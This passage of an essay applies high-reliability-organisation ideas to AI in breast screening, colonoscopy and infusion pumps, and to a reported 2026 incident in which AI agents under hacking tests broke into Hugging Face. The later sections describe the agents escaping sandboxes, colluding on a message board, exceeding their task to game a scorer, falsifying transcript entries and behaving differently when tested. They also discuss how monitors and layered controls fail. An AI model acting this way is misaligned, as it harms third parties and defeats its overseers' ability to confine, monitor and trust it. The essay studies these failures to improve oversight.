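| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists had 44% less reading to do. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, as *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes, so the average number of readings was

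0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1

per examination instead of 2.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That claim is too strong, since chance could easily produce such a difference. The researchers set out to show that the AI method was not much worse, meaning that its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the method narrowly met that standard.

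The increase in cancers found at screening is better established, but its value to patients is less certain. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may never have caused any. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more favourable, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Such cancers may well become dangerous later, and longer follow-up could show whether finding them early saved lives.

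The MASAI trial removed the second human reader from nine examinations in ten and still found more cancers. It kept the second reader for the examinations where a miss was most likely to matter. This does not necessarily contradict the HRO principle of redundancy, because a second reader is of little use where there is almost nothing to find. In a study of past examinations, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If the same share held in Sweden, about one in 18 of the examinations with two readers would contain a detectable cancer, compared with about one in 1,100 of those with one.

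The new arrangement makes one error more likely to weaken two safeguards. Two radiologists can make independent mistakes, but in MASAI the same software chose the number of readers and marked the images. If the software misses a tumour, the examination probably gets only one reader and no mark on the tumour. That radiologist may also look less carefully at an examination rated low-risk. In the overall results, such failures did not outweigh the benefits, but those results do not measure how well radiologists read the cancers that the software missed.

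*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another design, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than two radiologists alone, but it lacks the labour saving that makes MASAI attractive to hospitals with too few radiologists.

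Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says that starting takes little more than connecting the software to existing computer systems. Hospitals will also have to decide how to handle updates. In the study of past examinations, a newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of detected cancers, up from 87.1%. The newer version seems to be an improvement, but it also changes which women get a second reader. Because the trial tested the older version, this is a mild form of Antonsen's verification paradox.

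### Colonoscopy without the AI

A radiologist who has used AI marks for years may also become worse at reading images without them. A Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues was the first to look for such an effect in colonoscopy. Zhou (2025) reviews the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen, then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

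The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of 28 years, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" predicts such a decline, but three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. A change in attention seems more likely than a loss of skill. Zhou mentions another study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used detection software. Doctors who get used to waiting for a highlighted box might still search less widely when the software is off.

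The study was observational, so the patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. Some patients in the later group may have been examined without AI for reasons other than the date. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of the searching. If doctors were busier after the software arrived, that might explain why they found less. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

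The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so this difference alone should have raised detection slightly. After adjusting for this and other differences, the researchers found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the later group.

If the decline is real, its importance depends on how often the AI is available. A review of 44 randomised trials found that detection software raised the share of examinations with an adenoma by about 21%. Applied to the Polish centres' original rate, this gives

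28.4% × 1.21 ≈ 34.4%

with AI, compared with 22.4% without it. A centre that used AI in half of its examinations would average 28.4%, the same as before it bought the software. The gain would appear only if AI was nearly always on, and the centre would then depend on it during a breakdown. This combines figures from different groups of patients, so the true break-even point could be quite different.

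Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups might have performed worse than usual without it if they had already grown used to it. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study's results as reassuring. At Zhou's hospital in California, a three-month trial found no significant difference in detection with and without AI, and the unit stopped using the software.

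The Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring how their doctors perform without AI. This takes little extra effort if they already do some examinations without it. The result is too uncertain, though, to justify withholding software that helps patients.

### An infusion pump that sets its own rate

Trials of detection count what a doctor finds, but a machine can also change parts of the work that nobody measures. To look for such changes, Sujan and his colleagues studied how a 16-bed intensive care unit in England gave drugs through infusion pumps and what would happen if an AI took over part of the task.

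At present, a doctor prescribes a drug, and a nurse prepares the syringe, loads it into an infusion pump and enters the rate and duration. A second nurse checks the work. An autonomous pump could confirm the patient's identity and the prescription, calculate the rate and keep adjusting it as the patient's condition changes. A trial would test whether the algorithm chose safer rates than nurses do.

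Interviews with patients and staff, and observation of existing practice, brought up other effects:

- The second nurse's check is also a chance to teach and discuss, which would disappear along with the check.
- Nurses use the time at the pump to see how the patient is feeling. Patients worried that nurses would spend more time away from the bed, supervising machines.
- The AI needs complete records, which the hospital often lacks. Someone would have to fill the gaps, and this could use up the time that the pump saved.
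- Nurses would need enough skill to recognise a wrong rate. The unit had already seen their ability to calculate doses by hand decline after it introduced "smart" pumps that did the arithmetic.

Removing the second nurse resembles the change in MASAI, but the hospital would lose more than the check on the rate. While confirming it, a nurse might also notice that the patient had become confused or that a line had come loose. The AI would calculate the rate correctly but miss both. A hospital could keep these benefits by scheduling bedside visits and teaching separately, though busy units may drop visits that no longer include a specific task.

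The study concerned a pump that the unit did not yet use, so it identified possible effects without measuring them. An earlier comparison of British and American hospitals gives it some support, finding that whether infusion technology made patients safer depended largely on how each hospital used it.

Evidence on more independent AI systems is still scarce. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviewed AI that can plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. It found 13 reports that met its definition, and only two evaluated such a system with nurses at work. None tested who would be accountable for an error made with the AI, or how a patient could obtain redress.

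## Artificial intelligence laboratories and their agents in 2026

Hospitals have barely begun to test AI that plans and carries out its own steps, but the companies that build such agents run thousands of them at once. In 2018 the American computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that any high-risk AI system and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organisation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, which raised the question of whether an AI laboratory can meet Dietterich's standard.

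### Dietterich's three lessons

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) built on Scharre's comparison of weapon crews and drew three lessons. The first is about design. An AI system should watch its own behaviour, its human colleagues and its surroundings for anomalies and near misses. Its designers should combine several different models, so that an error in one does not decide the outcome. People should be able to predict what the system will do, and the system should pass a problem to whoever is best placed to solve it.

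The second lesson is that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the software also raised 2,451 false alarms:

2,451 ÷ (2,451 + 234) ≈ 0.91, or 91%.

Dietterich thought a police force could manage this if staff checked every alarm, but that an officer with the same software in a body camera could not when facing someone who may be armed.

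Dietterich's third lesson is that AI should monitor the organisation for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations, as every sailor on a carrier deck does. This is the most doubtful of the three lessons, because someone would then have to monitor the AI. He was thinking of user mistakes and software faults, and did not discuss software that goes beyond its assigned task to get a result.

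### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. The company had been measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. To see the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its products. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which customers could already use.

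The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to cut them off from the internet and from each other. They could fetch software packages through a shared internal service. OpenAI assumed that they would use the service only for this, that it would not give them access to the internet, and that each agent would work alone. It also had not meant to set impossible tasks.

All of this turned out to be wrong. Agents left each other messages on the package service and used flaws in it to reach the internet. There they found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed by mistake. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

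No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from these 198. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An agent passed by producing a particular piece of data, so one that correctly reported a task as impossible would presumably have failed. Almklov and Antonsen described a similar trap offshore, where software that allows no exceptions pushes a technician to enter a false reading.

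OpenAI invited researchers from METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. The text the agents wrote while working shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. At least one refused to take part and called it malicious, according to a passage that readers quote in a LessWrong forum discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

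The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. But they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

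Better protection for the answers would help stop an agent that is trying to get them, but it would do little to stop one that already has them and is trying to find out how to avoid getting caught.

### Seven weeks of warnings

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | It reports no action |
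| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced this to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken over the package service | Rebuilt the service, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
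| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity | Began an investigation |
| 20 July | Its evidence matched what Hugging Face had found | Told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

The attack on Hugging Face's servers began 46 days after the first sighting and two weeks after the first alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

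The decision of 27 June resembles one at Three Mile Island, where the shift supervisor attributed a hot pipe to a small leak he already knew about. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so the alarm had an innocent explanation. The staff found out who was scanning the network, but it was more important to find out why agents in a closed environment could scan it.

The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then the staff knew that agents had taken control of a service that helped confine them. The staff repaired the flaws they had found, but the next day agents got back onto the internet through other flaws. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, although a team had seen this in May. Dietterich notes that HROs spread news of a near miss throughout the organisation, instead of along a fixed reporting path, in the hope that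 it reaches someone who understands it.

### Sorting the causes with SOTEC

Carl Macrae, a researcher on risk and safety, developed a framework called SOTEC for accidents with autonomous systems. The name stands for five kinds of cause: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. According to Ansell's *The AI Two-Step*, Macrae applied it to the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car. He found technical faults, but also weak supervision, gaps in safety expertise and a poor interface.

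The table sorts the Hugging Face incident under the five headings, using their ordinary meanings. This sorting is an interpretation of the two reports, and neither Macrae nor OpenAI proposed it.

| Kind of cause | In the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Structural | Agents that were meant to be separate shared one service and one set of login details |
| Organisational | What one team saw in May did not reach the people who handled the alarms |
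| Technological | The package service had unknown flaws, and training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles |
| Epistemic | OpenAI believed that the sandbox worked and that agents would not cooperate |
| Cultural | Staff treated signs of a break-in as a normal part of testing, and resumed quickly |

The unknown flaws were the hardest to prevent because their developer did not know about them either. Correcting the organisational and cultural causes required no technical discovery.

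In one training task, an agent had to give a post a certain time, but the interface had no control for this. The agent took over more of the computer than it was supposed to, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common as training went on. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how people at NASA came to accept small departures from safe practice before the *Challenger* disaster. Training that rewards only the result can produce something similar in a model without anyone deciding to accept it.

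### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI cut off most routes from its research computers to the internet and put high-risk agents behind two separate layers of network controls. It shut down the research model and began rewriting its rules on who may stop a test.

OpenAI also expanded its use of automated monitors, which check what agents write and do and alert staff to suspicious behaviour. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. However, staff had already received an alarm two weeks before the attack and let the test continue.

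A new rule about uncertainty may therefore matter more than the monitors. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Doubt is now enough reason to stop, as it is on a carrier deck, whereas in June the test continued unless someone decided to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

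The rule will be hard to keep if there are too many alerts. Suppose that each of the 1,200 agents on the message board had caused one alert a day, or 50 an hour. The industrial guideline on alarms that Johnsen and Park cite allows an operator six urgent alarms an hour:

50 ÷ 6 ≈ 8.3,

so OpenAI would need nine people on duty day and night. Software can group related alerts, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that no single agent's record may reveal that a group is cooperating.

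AI summaries of the records can themselves be misleading. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they relied largely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. One of their AI analysts described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. They found no sign that this was deliberate, but it is still a practical reason to follow Dietterich's advice to combine different models.

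### Why extra layers protect less against cooperating agents

OpenAI concludes that each part of its security needs several independent controls, because agents would then have to defeat all of them at once. Such redundancy works well against random faults but less well against agents that search for gaps and tell each other what they find.

Suppose that a sandbox has two layers and that each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of getting through any one layer. If the agents work alone, one of them has to get through both. The chance that at least one succeeds is about

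1,200 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0012, or 0.12%.

If they share their discoveries, the first agent through a layer opens it for everyone. The chance that at least one agent gets through a given layer is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70,

and the chance that the group gets through both is 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.49, or 49%. Communication has made the failure about 400 times as likely, although neither layer has become weaker.

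These probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody interrupts the agents. In a laboratory, a second layer is useful mainly because it gives people time to interrupt the agents. If staff stop the test when the first layer fails, the agents never get to try the second.

### Agents that exceed their authority

The main problem with the OpenAI agents was that they took actions which, by their own written reasoning, were outside their task. They were also wrong about some things, including how their work would be scored. In the other cases, machines caused trouble by being wrong, or people misused them. The light at Three Mile Island misled the operators, and Patriot's computer misidentified a jet as a missile.

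The agents shared something close to Klein and colleagues' Basic Compact, the agreement to pursue a joint goal. They used words such as "hold", "veto" and "stop" to avoid disrupting each other's work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. This looks much like the heedful interrelating that Weick and Roberts saw on aircraft carriers. This cooperation made the agents more dangerous because the people in charge were not part of the agreement.

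An operator who supervises such agents has to check their methods as well as their results, because a correct result may come from an unacceptable method. An operator checking an arresting-gear setting only needs to confirm that the setting is correct.

### What a test record is worth

Laboratories normally use a model's test record to decide how far to trust it. That record is a poor guide if the model can recognise a test. David Robinson, who left OpenAI's safety team in 2026, warns that models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently in real use, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

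Suppose that a model does something forbidden in a share *p* of real tasks. It recognises a share *d* of tests and always behaves well in those. The rate that testers see is then

(1 − *d*) × *p*.

If 10,000 tests produce no violation, testers can be 95% confident that the rate in tests is below about 0.03%. The rate in real use could be much higher:

| Share of tests that the model recognises | Highest real rate that fits 10,000 clean tests |
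|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| 90% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 3% |
| All | No limit |

More tests of the same kind would not help much, because the laboratory does not know *d*. This problem differs from Antonsen's verification paradox because the model itself need not change after approval.

The July incident does not directly confirm Robinson's fear, because those agents knew they were taking a test and behaved badly to pass it. It does show how much conduct depends on the setting. OpenAI repeated the hacking tasks with the instructions and software from its products, and found that the tendency to break into other systems can fall more than a hundredfold.

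This is good news for customers, though OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. The same hundredfold reduction would have left seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents could not have helped each other as much as 700 could, but a single agent had found the first 14 sets of login details for Hugging Face.

Evidence from one setting has misled engineers about another before. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing defended a new subsystem of the 737 MAX by pointing to its good record in a military tanker, although the airliner's version had important differences that pilots did not know about.

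People also behave better when someone is watching, as French inspectors found with airline crews. Aviation partly addresses this by measuring ordinary work. Radar records from normal flights showed how often pilots disobeyed TCAS instructions, which a simulator test would probably have missed. A laboratory can likewise monitor its agents during real tasks.

But this works only if the records are reliable, and the agents also tried to falsify theirs. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the entries they noticed were small trials, but they could not rule out having missed better attempts. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs.

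### Should a laboratory run like a nuclear plant?

Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches. In an October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that the company had grown by trial and error and now needed "something much closer to perfection the first time". Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes his proposal that AI companies copy nuclear plants' layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. In WBOI's radio interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he added the example of an airport, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash. He thought trial and error had worked well enough while OpenAI's products were chatbots that could only talk.

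According to Ynet's Hebrew news report *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר*, OpenAI told its critics that it was tightening its security procedures and did not hesitate to pause training or delay a launch when necessary. It did stop all work on the research model on 25 July. But Robinson's complaint was about what happens before an emergency, and a company that is willing to pause after a break-in can still overlook the signs that one is coming.

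Ynet also reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers days earlier, saying that they had shared sensitive information with outsiders. The HROs that the Berkeley group studied went out of their way to reward people who reported problems. Dismissals in a safety team can discourage such reporting, even if the company had good reason to protect its secrets.

Robinson's comparison is open to a serious objection, because HROs run technology that they understand well and learned much of what they know from accidents. The physics of a reactor does not change, but a laboratory trains a new model every few months and discovers afterwards what it can do. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, aviation and nuclear power developed their methods through hundreds of accidents and thousands of deaths. Robinson believes that losing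 control of an advanced AI could do more harm than any meltdown, and could be irreversible. If he is right, laboratories need the reliability of an HRO but cannot achieve it by learning from accidents, as HROs did.

Kroll and colleagues argue that established safety methods can be applied to AI, even though it is new. They argue that disasters such as *Challenger* happened because organisations failed to act on dangers that people already knew about. They see the same conditions in the technology industry, including constant rush, weak internal controls and a reluctance to hear bad news. They recommend measures including senior safety posts and protection for habitually critical employees. They also argue that good test scores and well-behaved models are necessary but cannot show that a whole system is safe.

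The Hugging Face incident supports much of this. OpenAI did not need a new science of AI to take the sightings in May and June seriously. Laboratories can also learn from their many near misses instead of from deaths. METR has recorded dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the worst in depth. The nuclear industry set up a similar system for sharing incident reports after Three Mile Island, because a warning from Davis-Besse had not reached other plants.

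Kroll and colleagues are less convincing when they dismiss concern about risk "from AI" as a distraction. Better reporting might have stopped the attack, but the lack of it does not explain why more than 90% of the 533 agents already on the board quickly joined in. An investigator has to study how training shaped the agents as well as how the company was run.

Laboratories can adopt several habits of high-reliability organisations now, such as stopping when in doubt and sharing news of near misses. They cannot yet claim to be high-reliability organisations themselves, because they have no long record of safe operation, and the Berkeley studies do not settle whether these habits would produce one.

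Slowing development is another possible remedy. In Perrow's terms, it would loosen the coupling by giving people more time between models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has endorsed his plan. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for training these models, calls Amodei's concerns a "distraction". He says laboratories whose experiments have become unsafe should shut down, and he points to the legal penalties they already face.

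### Safety cases and outside evaluators

Some AI safety researchers want laboratories to write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The UK's nuclear regulator already expects something similar from plant operators.

A safety case for the ExploitGym tests would have had to claim that no agent could affect computers outside the test. By 7 July, when testing resumed, OpenAI had evidence against every claim that this depended on:

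| Supporting claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach the internet | They had reached it on 26 May |
| Agents cannot work together | They had exchanged messages since May |
| Staff will stop a test that goes wrong | They had let one continue after the alarm of 27 June |

Writing the claims down would have made the contradiction easier to see, but only if someone compared them with events. The team that saw the message board in May would have needed to know that the safety of later tests depended on no such board existing. Kroll and colleagues warn that risk management can become an exercise done for its own sake, and a safety case that nobody reopens after an incident would be an example.

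Outside evaluators could make that comparison. Anthropic has promised to bring them in, and on 29 September the heads of the leading AI companies made a similar commitment at the White House. The commitment is voluntary, and President Trump opposes government regulation of AI.

The METR investigation gives some idea of what evaluators inside a laboratory could achieve. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the three researchers back twice, for six days in all. Each return changed their understanding. They had thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. A permanent evaluator at the laboratory would have more time to correct such errors, and might have been there in May.

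The investigation also shows the limits of access by invitation. OpenAI set the period, and both sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover OpenAI's response or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. The researchers could not run the main model. They took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

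One commenter in the LessWrong discussion therefore asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has after an air crash. After the Washington collision, the NTSB could blame the FAA, another government agency, without asking its permission. An evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill is in a weaker position. It would also need the authority to stop a test. Access alone was not enough on 27 June, when staff with full access to the laboratory let the ExploitGym run continue.
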